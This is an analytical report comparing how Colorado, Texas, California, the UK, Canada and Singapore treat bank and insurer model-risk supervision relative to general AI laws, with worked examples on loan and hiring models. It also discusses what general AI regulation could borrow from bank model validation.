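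The bank would then cite a footnote in the 2026 guidance, where the Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that its principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The loan model is one of these. Supervisors can also still act on violations of law, including unlawful discrimination. The guidance defines model risk in financial terms, but that definition still covers discrimination that costs the bank money. The exemption also accepted "any" guidance or regulations, so the bank could add Regulation B, the binding rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

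A consumer advocate would reply that the guidance had to "impose requirements" for the exemption to apply. The agencies state in the 2026 text that they are not setting "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", so it contains no requirements to compare with Colorado's duties. The word "guidance" could still have a purpose on this reading, since some guidance explains how to comply with a binding rule.

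The advocate's best argument is about audits. The 2026 guidance does not tell banks to audit their models for discrimination, and Regulation B bans discrimination but does not require regular audits. The bank therefore fails this test even if a court accepts all its other arguments.

The advocate could also point to differences in scope:

- The guidance lets a bank that considers a model immaterial do little more than list and monitor it, whereas Colorado required an assessment every year. The OCC had also told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation.
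- The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while Colorado's law had no such threshold.
- If the bank used a language model to read employment letters, that system would be outside the guidance altogether. It is unclear whether this would cost the bank its exemption for everything or only for that system.

The bank could also point out that Colorado defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact. If federal law no longer makes a disparate impact unlawful, Colorado's duty shrinks and is easier to match. But the definition also covered groups protected by state law, so the outcome would depend on what Colorado's other laws prohibit.

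The advocate has the stronger case, mainly because of the audits. The bank's position was already doubtful before 2026, since the OCC's handbook only suggested checks for bias and the 2011 guidance did not focus on discrimination. Few banks, if any, could have been confident that they qualified for the exemption.

The design did have an advantage for applicants. A bank had to meet the conditions continuously, so if federal rules became weaker, the exemption would lapse and the state's duties would apply in full. The disadvantage for banks was that the clause gave them no time to prepare. A bank that relied on the older guidance would have needed impact assessments as soon as the agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. In practice, many banks would probably have continued as before until the attorney general challenged one of them.

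### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Polis signed on 14 May, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining requirements are mostly to tell people what happened and give them a way to respond.

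The new law covers any technology that uses personal data to produce a score, prediction or similar output, if that output materially influences a decision about matters such as lending, insurance, housing or jobs. It does not have to be AI, so Colorado avoids the European argument over whether a simple scorecard counts. Since the example bank built its loan model for its own use, it would be only a deployer in Colorado, not a developer too. It would have to:

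1. tell applicants, before it uses the model, that an automated system will influence the decision
2. send anyone who gets an adverse outcome, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the model's role, with instructions for getting more information and using their rights
3. let those people correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision
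4. keep records for at least three years.

The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the available evidence and not simply defer to the model. In the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, lawyers who advise lenders call this review unworkable and "counterproductive from a fair lending standpoint", presumably because reviewers' discretion can introduce bias. That concern is reasonable, but the bank could check the reviewers' decisions for bias, as it does with overrides. The workload also looks modest. If a tenth of the 5,100 people refused in the earlier fairness test asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the total would be 255 hours, or about six weeks for one employee.

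Federal law already requires lenders to send a notice when they refuse credit. Under Colorado's new law, that notice also satisfies the state's notice duty if it contains everything Colorado requires. A standard federal letter gives the reasons for a refusal but does not explain the role of a model or the right to a human review, so the bank would have to add that information. This is an integration clause rather than deemed compliance, because it lets the bank send one letter instead of two but doesn't reduce what the bank has to tell people.

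Lawyers for lenders have also asked what happens where federal law requires no notice. Suppose a bank offers $5,000 to an applicant who requested $10,000, and the applicant accepts. Federal rules don't require a refusal letter, but Colorado might treat the smaller loan as an adverse outcome. It is also unclear when a higher price counts as adverse, because the law covers a price difference only if it is likely to materially limit or fundamentally alter the person's access to credit.

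The exclusions cover technology for preventing fraud, detecting money laundering, complying with sanctions and protecting computer systems. The law also excludes marketing, some spreadsheets and general chatbots that nobody intends for these decisions and whose terms of use forbid using them that way.

The attorney general must write rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The draft rules, published in August, set detailed standards for when a system "materially influences" a decision and what counts as a meaningful human review, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The law also allows guidance on how state and federal notices fit together, which could settle the question about smaller loans.

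Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company generally has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. If the example bank had a national charter, the attorney general could still sue it but could not inspect it as a supervisor would, because federal law mostly reserves that power for the OCC.

A model that discriminates does not in itself violate the new law. Victims and the state have to rely on Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, under which complying with the new law is no defence. The 2026 law replaces the 2024 law's heavy duties with lighter ones and drops its exemption for banks. Applicants refused by banks probably gain from this change if the old exemption would have applied, because they now get a notice and a chance of review. They lose if it would not have applied, because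 the bank no longer has to look for discrimination.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged Colorado's 2024 law in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The lenders' lawyers instead say the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until the new rules are final and the court has ruled on a request for a longer block. These may be two accounts of the same step.

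The case could still affect the replacement law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless the litigation delays it. Part of the challenge may no longer matter because the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

### Texas, California and other states

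The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. A federally insured bank or credit union counts as complying with this ban if it complies with all federal and state banking laws and regulations.

Unlike Colorado's 2024 law, the Texas act does not require banking law to be as strict as its ban on intentional discrimination, so if federal regulators weakened their rules, the Texas standard for banks would weaken too. The practical effect is small, because federal law already prohibits intentional discrimination in lending. If courts read the exemption literally, a bank that broke an unrelated banking rule would lose its protection. Non-bank lenders get no protection, even if they use an identical model.

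California exempts data rather than institutions. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, cover lending. But the underlying privacy law excludes personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That exclusion covers most of what a loan applicant tells a bank, so the rules would largely not apply to the example bank's loan model, though they could apply to software that screens its job applicants.

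The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act mainly governs how financial firms share and protect customers' information. It does not require anyone to test a credit model or let an applicant appeal, so compliance with it is a poor substitute for rules on automated decisions. Colorado's 2026 law has no general exclusion based on the Act. Consumer Finance Monitor expects Colorado's rules to influence AI policy more widely because they cover data that California's rules exclude.

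The table compares the main approaches.

| Law | Banks | Insurers | If federal banking rules weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (never took effect) | Exempt if federal or state banking rules are equivalent and require discrimination audits | Exempt if subject to the state's insurance algorithm law | The exemption could lapse |
| Colorado, 2026 | No exemption, but one notice can serve both laws | Exempt for insurance business on the same basis | State duties stay the same |
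| Texas, 2025 | Compliant with the discrimination ban if they obey all banking laws | Exempt from the ban if subject to insurance laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices | The standard for banks weakens too |
| California's rules | Most customer data excluded | Insurance decisions not listed | State duties stay the same |

In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed an AI bill with an exemption for supervised banks, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois has regulated AI in hiring since January 2026 without a special exemption for banks, which makes sense because a bank's hiring software poses much the same risks as any other employer's.

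### Why the insurance exemption is easier to defend

States are the main regulators of insurance in the United States. Colorado's exemption for insurers relies on a 2021 state law that bars them from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. The ban can cover a model that nobody designed to discriminate, because it applies when the model's use correlates with a characteristic such as race and produces a disproportionately negative outcome beyond what the insurance risk reasonably justifies.

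Colorado's insurance law addresses the same harm as its 2024 AI law, and the same legislature controls both. If legislators weaken the insurance law, they can see the effect on the exemption that relies on it. Federal agencies, by contrast, could change the benchmark for the bank exemption without considering Colorado.

The insurance commissioner's governance rule first applied to life insurers in 2023, and the commissioner extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. Insurers must document how they use outside data and models, oversee them at a senior level, test for unfair discrimination and report to the state. But the exemption in the 2024 law covered insurers generally, so a home insurer could have benefited before the commissioner wrote any detailed rules for its business.

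Testing is harder to settle than governance. In 2023 the commissioner's staff drafted a rule under which life insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more would lead to further tests to find the cause. The loan model's approval rates of 60% and 45% differ by 15 points, well above this threshold. Rates of 96% and 92% differ by only four points, so this test would miss the gap, as the approval ratio does.

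The 2026 law sensibly narrowed the insurance exemption to the business of insurance, so an insurer's hiring software has to meet the same rules as any other company's. It also lets the commissioner write new rules on what insurers tell consumers, an area where the AI law would otherwise have given applicants more information than insurance law did.

Most other states have no equivalent of the 2021 law. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin, and about half the states had issued a version of it by late 2025. In it, regulators ask each insurer to have a written programme for its AI systems that covers governance, testing, outside vendors and the risk of unfair discrimination, and they list the documents that examiners may request.

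The bulletin is a better substitute for a general AI law than the 2026 bank guidance in two ways. It covers generative AI, and it ties the strength of an insurer's controls to the risk for consumers, while banks rank models mainly by their importance to the bank. Its main weakness is that, like the bank guidance, it creates few duties of its own. It mostly explains how regulators apply existing laws on unfair trade practices and discrimination, so its value depends on how strong those laws are and how often examiners ask insurers for documents.

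New York's financial regulator went further in a 2024 letter that asked insurers to test their models for disparate impact and look for less discriminatory alternatives. Federal examiners used to expect much the same of lenders.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a legislative proposal to override them. The order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of the problem. The proposal was supposed to exempt state laws on certain subjects, including child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but the order did not list banking or insurance.

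Colorado's ban remained a target after its repeal. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration specifically mentioned it in a July proposal. But an order or an agency's proposal cannot by itself cancel a state law. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal move since the 2025 order, argues that no president or agency has that power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress.

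In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Which laws it would override depends largely on what counts as development. A rule that lenders must explain refusals would probably survive because it covers the use of a model. Colorado's requirement that vendors describe their training data is more likely to be overridden.

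Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law generally does not override state insurance regulation unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. A general federal override of state AI laws would therefore probably leave Colorado's 2021 insurance law in place. The Act's protection is less clear for a state AI law that covers every industry, including insurance, because its purpose is not to regulate insurance.

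State rules for banks are more vulnerable to legal challenge, even without a new federal law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act stops states from adding certain duties for lenders that reject applicants because of a credit report, so a lender could challenge parts of Colorado's notice requirement. National banks can also argue that a state consumer law does not apply to them if it significantly interferes with their federal powers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, however, generally preserves state laws that give applicants more protection.

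In early December 2026, state AI laws were still in place. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, although a federal standard is possible. If Congress writes one, it will have to decide, as Colorado did, whether to treat bank supervision as a substitute and what should happen if that supervision changes.

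## Countries that extend model rules without a general AI law

The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore have no general AI law, so they have not had to decide, as Colorado did, how one should treat banks. Their financial supervisors have instead added AI to their own rules or proposed to do so. Applicants depend on ordinary consumer, privacy and equality law where those rules don't protect them.

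### Which British banks the principles bind

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms, but only if the PRA allows them to calculate capital requirements with their own models. It does not cover credit unions, insurers or the British branches of foreign banks.

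Few firms meet that condition. A blogger on the financial technology site Finextra counted 23 by late 2024. That is about 3% of the 686 deposit-takers the PRA supervises, according to its *Business Plan 2026/27*, although the 23 include the largest lenders.

The PRA first proposed the principles for all banks. *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to comments, explains that the PRA narrowed their scope because it had not yet defined which small banks would qualify for simpler rules. It promised to return to the banks it left out. In April 2026 it still expected those banks only to follow its older principles for stress-testing models, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn, and to meet a general duty to manage their risks (PRA's *LIAF01/26*, 2026).

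SS1/23 would not apply to the example bank's personal loan model if the bank calculated all its capital with the standard percentages. But if the bank had permission to use its own model for mortgages alone, SS1/23 would cover every model it has, including the one for personal loans, even though the loan applicants would be the same.

### What the British principles cover

The PRA defines a model much as the 2011 American guidance did, but its definition also covers methods with qualitative output, such as text or a recommendation. Several banks questioned this difference, and the PRA replied that it wanted to include AI that recommends products to customers. The principles apply regardless of technology, so a language model that reads employment letters for the loan model would also count as a model.

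Banks should also consider applying the principles to fixed rules that are complex and materially affect business decisions. The principles would probably still not cover the student lender Earnest's automatic refusal of applicants without citizenship or a green card, because that rule was very simple.

A bank that buys a model has to satisfy itself that the model was validated as strictly as the bank's own models, check that the vendor's data are relevant, and compare the model's estimates with the bank's own results. The PRA accepts that vendors may keep trade secrets, as long as the bank has enough documentation to validate its own use of the model.

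The most distinctive feature is that each bank must make a named senior manager, usually the chief risk officer, responsible for its model risk framework. The board must also set limits on model risk and challenge the results of the most important models. At JPMorgan in 2012, reviewers saw the weakness in a model but could not delay its use. Making a senior manager responsible partly addresses that problem, because that person now has something to lose if reviewers are ignored. But the bank assesses its own compliance each year, and the PRA does not routinely ask to see the result.

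Applicants benefit indirectly from the PRA's SS1/23. Its definition of model risk includes breaking the law and damaging the bank's reputation, so a discriminatory model can be a serious risk even if it loses the bank little money. A bank may consider how many customers a model affects when it ranks the model's importance. The training data must be free of inappropriate bias and represent the "customer base" the model is intended for. A refused applicant never becomes a customer, so a bank could read this as excluding immigrants it turns away. For a model that approves loans, the more sensible reading includes everyone who applies. SS1/23 doesn't require the bank to tell applicants anything.

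### What the PRA found

On 20 and 22 October 2025 the PRA discussed machine learning with 21 firms. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe weaknesses its supervisors had seen. Some banks' policies rated every AI model as at least medium complexity, while their inventories listed some of these models as low complexity. Most banks tied how often they monitored a model to its importance but set no numerical minimum. The PRA warned that checking every six months may be too infrequent for a model that updates itself.

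The slides also include a test of the tools that banks use to explain models. PRA researchers used data in which they knew the true importance of each input, then applied four explanation methods to four types of model. In three of the 16 combinations, the input ranked second in importance was really 35th or 36th. This happened mainly because the tools treat inputs as independent, while real inputs, such as income and savings, usually move together. The PRA concluded that such tools are likely to mislead. That is a stronger conclusion than the Stanford and FinRegLab researchers reached, but both results support testing a tool before relying on it.

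The PRA also warns that if a dataset leaves out part of the population, the portion held back for an out-of-sample test does too, and the model passes. The example bank's test would have this flaw because its records contain few recent immigrants.

The PRA did not publish how many banks had each weakness, so these findings cannot be compared with the ECB's review. They do indicate that the problems persisted more than a year after the principles took effect. In a January 2026 letter, two PRA directors told banks to prioritise fixing shortcomings the PRA had identified (Gerken and Wallis, 2026, in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*). They also announced that the remaining firms with annual review meetings would start moving to meetings every two years.

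The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings in late 2025, several banks called SS1/23 pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Support from the firms that a regime binds is weak evidence that it protects anyone else. Their criticism is more informative. Several said that validation based on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs would not work for generative AI or for agents that act on their own, and they wanted more emphasis on testing results and setting limits. In April 2026 the Bank of England told ministers that it intended to build on the principles in SS1/23 that year.

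### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The strongest challenge came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators. It published a report on 20 January 2026 based on 84 written submissions. The committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to prevent harm to consumers and markets, and criticised a "wait and see" approach, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

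The committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, to run stress tests for a market shock driven by AI. It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and which managers are accountable for harm. It did not ask for a general AI law. The committee was also concerned about outside suppliers that are critical to finance, which could include AI and cloud providers. Regulators have had powers over such companies since 2025, but the government decides which ones the powers cover, as Lewis Silkin explains, and it had not chosen any by the time of the committee's report.

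The government and regulators replied on 16 April. The Treasury agreed with the committee that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities for consumers and the economy (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA has since partly met the request for guidance by publishing examples of good and poor practice in October, which it updated on 1 December (FCA's *AI in financial services*, 2026). These examples can show lenders what the FCA considers poor practice, but do not create new duties.

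The FCA also commissioned the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that made seven recommendations. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will leave its main consumer protection rule and its rules on senior managers unchanged, but will review within three to six months which activities it regulates. The review of regulated activities could matter more to companies that sell scores or AI agents to lenders than any guidance.

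The debate is partly about who should bear the uncertainty. Under broad principles, a bank can adapt as technology changes, but it has to guess what its supervisor will accept. The committee's case is strongest on suppliers, because even very clear rules about a bank's duties don't give a regulator access to the companies that supply it.

### Canada

Canada's government tried to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a wider bill introduced in June 2022. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would also have given people a right to an explanation of important automated decisions.

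Meanwhile the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, was rewriting its own guidance. The final version, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), came out on 11 September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers every federally regulated financial institution except pension plans, including insurers and foreign bank branches, while the 2017 version covered only deposit-takers. The new guideline therefore applies to many firms of the kind that SS1/23 leaves out.

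OSFI defines a model more broadly than the PRA does. Its definition includes any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. Firms complained that this was too broad and asked whether they could exclude minor uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. In a letter accompanying the guideline, OSFI's executive director Amar Munipalle (2025) refused to narrow the definition or create a separate standard for generative AI. But a firm can skip most of the process for a model whose risk it rates as negligible. The example bank could give that rating to a tool that drafts marketing emails, but would struggle to do so for one that reads employment letters, because an error there changes who gets a loan.

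OSFI was equally strict about models that firms buy. Firms wanted a grace period for validating vendors' updates after they had gone live, and special treatment when vendors will not share documents. OSFI granted neither, although a bank may allow limited use of a model before validation is complete. If a vendor's product relies on another company's model, the review should cover that model too. These requirements put pressure on banks to negotiate better contracts, and a small bank may lose access to some products.

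Like the American agencies, OSFI defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, but its definition also covers damage to reputation. Firms may consider customer impacts when they rate a model, and should consider whether it could produce biased outcomes or have negative social and ethical effects. Still, OSFI presents unfair results mainly as a threat to the institution's reputation. The guideline does not entitle a refused applicant to a reason, a review or notice that a model was involved.

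Provinces supervise most credit unions, and many lenders that take no deposits have no prudential supervisor. E-23 does not cover these firms.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. It proposed giving firms 12 months to comply after it issues the final version, so the deadline would fall in 2027 at the earliest. The guidelines may change before they are final.

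Singapore's proposed guidelines cover AI rather than models in general. They would apply to all the financial institutions that the authority supervises, and to generative AI and AI agents as well as older machine learning. They might therefore exclude a traditional scorecard but would cover a chatbot. Firms would list their AI uses and rank them by impact, complexity and how far the firm relies on them. Impact includes effects on customers, so an applicant's loss can raise the ranking directly. Firms would remain responsible for AI they buy, and would need controls for fairness, explanation and human oversight that suit the risk.

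The authority's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency go further for individuals, who should be able to ask for an explanation of an AI-driven decision and request a review. But the principles are voluntary. The new guidelines would not cover licensed moneylenders, who serve many people whom banks refuse, because the Ministry of Law oversees them instead of the financial supervisor.

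### Are supervisors really faster?

Supervisors can act faster than the EU did. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for credit scoring begin in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. The PRA took just under two years from consultation to the date its principles applied. OSFI took almost three and a half years from its draft, and would have taken longer if it had granted the three-year transition that firms requested. Legislators can also act quickly when they require little. Colorado's 2026 law applies less than eight months after the governor signed it.

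The clearer advantage is that a supervisor can tighten or loosen its rules without a new statute. The American agencies, for example, replaced the 2011 guidance without asking for comments.

These regimes reach all of a bank's models, but they do not cover every lender. SS1/23 and E-23 apply to trading, loss-reserve and pricing models, most of which are outside the AI Act's high-risk list. Both would also cover the separate pricing system that a European bank could use to avoid the high-risk duties.

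### What a refused applicant can do

The supervisors' rules give applicants no rights of their own, but other laws sometimes do.

| Protection | United Kingdom | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and human review after an automated refusal | Legal right | Québec only | Voluntary principles |
| Ban on lending rules that unintentionally disadvantage an ethnic group | Yes, unless the lender can justify them | Yes, unless the lender can justify them | No general law |

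In Britain, new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to a guide by the vendor GLACIS (2026). A company that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell them, let them put their case and ask for human intervention. The example bank's automatic cutoff would trigger these duties unless loan officers genuinely reconsidered every refusal.

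Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender may not apply a practice that puts people of one ethnic or national origin at a particular disadvantage unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The rule covers both banks and non-bank lenders, whatever their intent. American federal bank examiners no longer look for this kind of disadvantage. If a minority applicant challenged the loan model over its approval ratio of 0.75, avoiding defaults would plainly be a legitimate aim, but the bank would find it hard to call the model proportionate if a fairer version cost it almost nothing.

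The applicant would struggle to find evidence of discrimination because nobody outside the bank knows the two groups' approval rates. SS1/23 does not require the bank to publish them or to search for a fairer model. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can demand documents in a formal investigation, but it lacks the routine access that equality bodies have under the EU AI Act. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. It mainly helps customers a firm accepts, and consumers cannot sue under it.

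Giving borrowers more information may help them less than lawmakers expect. *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry association AFIA, describes an FCA experiment in which people struggled to find errors in credit decisions. A list of the data the AI had used made it harder for them to notice wrong inputs, though it helped them challenge faulty reasoning. The consumer group Which? has also warned that people who refuse to share their data could be shut out of credit because lenders know too little about them. Immigrants with short credit histories face much the same problem, though not by choice.

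Canada's human rights law also bans practices with discriminatory effects, unless a bank can show that changing them would cause it undue hardship. Applicants can complain to a public commission without going to court first. Provincial laws apply similar principles to lenders that OSFI does not supervise and E-23 therefore does not cover. Rights to an explanation are much less consistent. Since September 2023, Québec has required companies to tell people about fully automated decisions, explain the main reasons on request and let them put their case to an employee, although how far this binds federally regulated banks is open to dispute. Federal privacy law lets people see and correct their data, but does not entitle them to have a person reconsider the decision.

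The claim that applicants have few direct rights is most accurate in Singapore. The constitution's guarantee of equality protects people only against the state, and the Workplace Fairness Act of 2025 covers employment. Privacy law lets people see and correct their personal data, but this would not help an immigrant whose data were right but whose estimate was wrong. That person would depend on whether the bank followed the voluntary principles and how closely the supervisor checked.

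## What general AI law can borrow from bank model validation

Companies outside finance have no supervisor with long experience of inspecting models, so a general AI law would have to create the same safeguards itself. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), nothing in model risk management is specific to finance. It suits any organisation that delegates important decisions to models and bears the consequences of their errors. Many organisations bear only some of those consequences. A bank loses money on bad loans, but a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, and in many other uses of AI nearly all the harm falls on outsiders.

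### Two voluntary frameworks

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists recommended practices under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and companies choose which to follow. NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice on its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Such edits would also change the effect of any law that relied on the framework, just as changes to federal bank guidance would have changed the effect of Colorado's 2024 exemption.

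ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers risk and impact assessment, monitoring, internal audit and regular management reviews, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Information technology*. Outside firms can certify that a company follows it, and a companion standard from 2025 sets rules for those firms (iTeh Standards, 2025). The certificate applies to the company's management system, so a certified company could still sell a hiring tool that ranks people badly.

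The EU has a quality management standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. The standard covers system changes, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents, and explains how its contents correspond to ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It enters into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). An ISO certificate does not bring the presumption of compliance that official European standards do.

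The table gives the nearest equivalents to six parts of model risk management. The last column relies on NIST's mapping of its own framework to the final draft of the ISO standard.

| Part | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inventory | EU database of high-risk systems | Inventory of AI systems | Records of data, tools, computing power and staff |
| Ranking by materiality | Risk tiers set by law | Effort matched to the company's risk tolerance | The company's own risk assessment |
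| Independent challenge | For most listed uses, the provider's own assessment | Reviewers from outside the development team | Internal audit |
| Comparison with outcomes | Monitoring by the provider | Monitoring of systems in use | Monitoring and evaluation |
| Limits on use | Instructions that deployers must follow | Documented scope of use | Control on intended use |
| Bought-in models | Written agreements between providers and their suppliers | Policies on third-party risks and failures | Control on suppliers |

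### Inventory and ranking

An inventory is the easiest part to copy because it needs no outcome data and little money. The EU AI Act's database is a partial substitute. It covers high-risk systems, as well as systems for listed uses that providers have judged not to be high-risk. But among deployers, only public authorities have to register. A job applicant could look up a hiring tool without learning which private employers use it, and the Act does not require those employers to keep a full list of the AI systems they use.

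NIST recommends that companies keep a list of their AI systems but lets each company decide how much effort to put into it. The matching ISO clauses concern the resources behind AI systems more than the systems themselves. A general law could require any company that uses software to help make important decisions about people to list every such system, including those it considers exempt. The exempt systems matter most because, if an employer wrongly treats a CV filter as ordinary software, the list may be the only evidence that the filter exists.

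Ranking models by importance would also transfer to general AI law, but only with a different measure. Suppose an employer pays €40,000 a year for a tool that screens 50,000 applicants. The tool is a minor model by a bank's usual measure of exposure, but it may be the employer's most important one by the number of people affected.

The AI Act avoids this problem because its tiers do not depend on the money at stake. But it lets providers scale their quality management to the size of their own organisation, as long as they keep the rigour needed to comply, even though a vendor with ten employees can have a tool that screens millions of people. Under NIST's framework, two employers with the same tool could reasonably choose different levels of testing because they tolerate different amounts of risk. A better rule would keep the legal tiers as a minimum and require more testing when a tool affects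 more people or its wrong decisions are harder to reverse.

### Challenge from outside the development team

EU supervisors approve the models that set banks' capital requirements, but no outsider has to approve a model that decides who gets a job interview. The Act's text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, applies the same self-assessment to credit scoring, hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts.

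Banks can use ordinary lending models without outside permission, relying on their own staff to challenge the models. Under NIST's framework, regular assessments should include internal experts from outside the development team, independent assessors or both. This provides for independence and, to some extent, expertise, but it does not give assessors the standing to get a model changed. Internal audit under the ISO standard can be weaker still, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without running the model.

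A general law could close much of this gap without licensing anyone. It could require a named reviewer who did not help build the system, and require the provider to answer each of the reviewer's objections in writing before launch. A five-person start-up would have to hire a reviewer. If a review took 80 hours at €150 an hour, it would cost €12,000. A provider selling a tool to hundreds of employers could afford that, but it would be a serious barrier for a tool built for one. A hired reviewer who wants repeat business also has a reason to be lenient, so authorities would need to check some reviews against their own tests.

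### Limits on use and bought-in models

A bank's committee can approve a model on conditions, such as a maximum loan size, and relax them as evidence arrives. In the AI Act's simpler version, the provider describes the system's intended purpose and known limits, and deployers have to follow its instructions. The weakness is that the provider writes the limits for its own product. Independent reviewers could set temporary limits instead. For example, they could let a hiring tool suggest candidates but not reject anyone until it has scored 5,000 people and the employer has checked a sample of the low scores.

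Bank practice is stricter than the AI Act about purchased models. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor's model, validate it and keep comparing its results with outcomes, even if the vendor withholds the code. The AI Act leaves most testing to the provider. Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the provider the information and access it needs, though suppliers of free open-source components are mostly exempt. A deployer must check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, but it need not validate the tool on its own applicants.

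Copying the bank rule for every employer would be a mistake, because a small employer makes too few hires to test a tool statistically. If an employer makes 30 hires a year and 70% usually work out, it expects 21 successes, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 16 to 26. A tool that raised the rate to 80% would raise the expected number only to 24, so the employer could not tell whether it had worked. For a vendor with 200 such customers, the same improvement would raise the expected total from 4,200 to 4,800, a difference far too large to be luck. The vendor should therefore do the statistical testing, using results that employers are required to share, and each employer should check that it uses the tool for the purpose and the kind of applicants that the vendor tested.

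### Hiring tools and missing outcomes

A more basic flaw in those results is that they cover only the people an employer hired. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, and 200 of them would do well. A tool picks 100 people for interview, including 60 of the 200. The employer hires ten of them, nine of whom do well. Its records show a 90% success rate, but not that the tool rejected 140 capable people. The employer learns how 1% of its applicants perform, while the example bank, which approved 6,900 of 12,000 applicants in its fairness test, eventually learns the repayment outcomes of 57.5%.

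Job performance is also harder to define than default. A manager's rating may reflect the manager's own preferences, whereas a bank's accounts record whether a payment was missed.

Missing outcomes can distort a model in either direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses a hiring manager who holds African American applicants to a higher standard than white ones. Few enter the training data, but those who do had to be better than their white colleagues. An algorithm trained on these records may therefore overestimate the productivity of African American applicants in general. Scarce data can also make a model too pessimistic about a group, as with the example bank's immigrants. Validators cannot tell which error a model makes by looking only at people who were selected.

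One remedy is to select some people in order to learn about them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared two algorithms on a large American company's records of applicants for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. A conventional algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring algorithm picked those with the highest upper limit on that estimate. Suppose one applicant's estimate is 30%, give or take 2 points, and another's is 25%, give or take 10, because the company has seen few similar people. The conventional algorithm picks the first applicant. The exploring algorithm picks the second, because the upper limit is 35% for the second applicant and 32% for the first.

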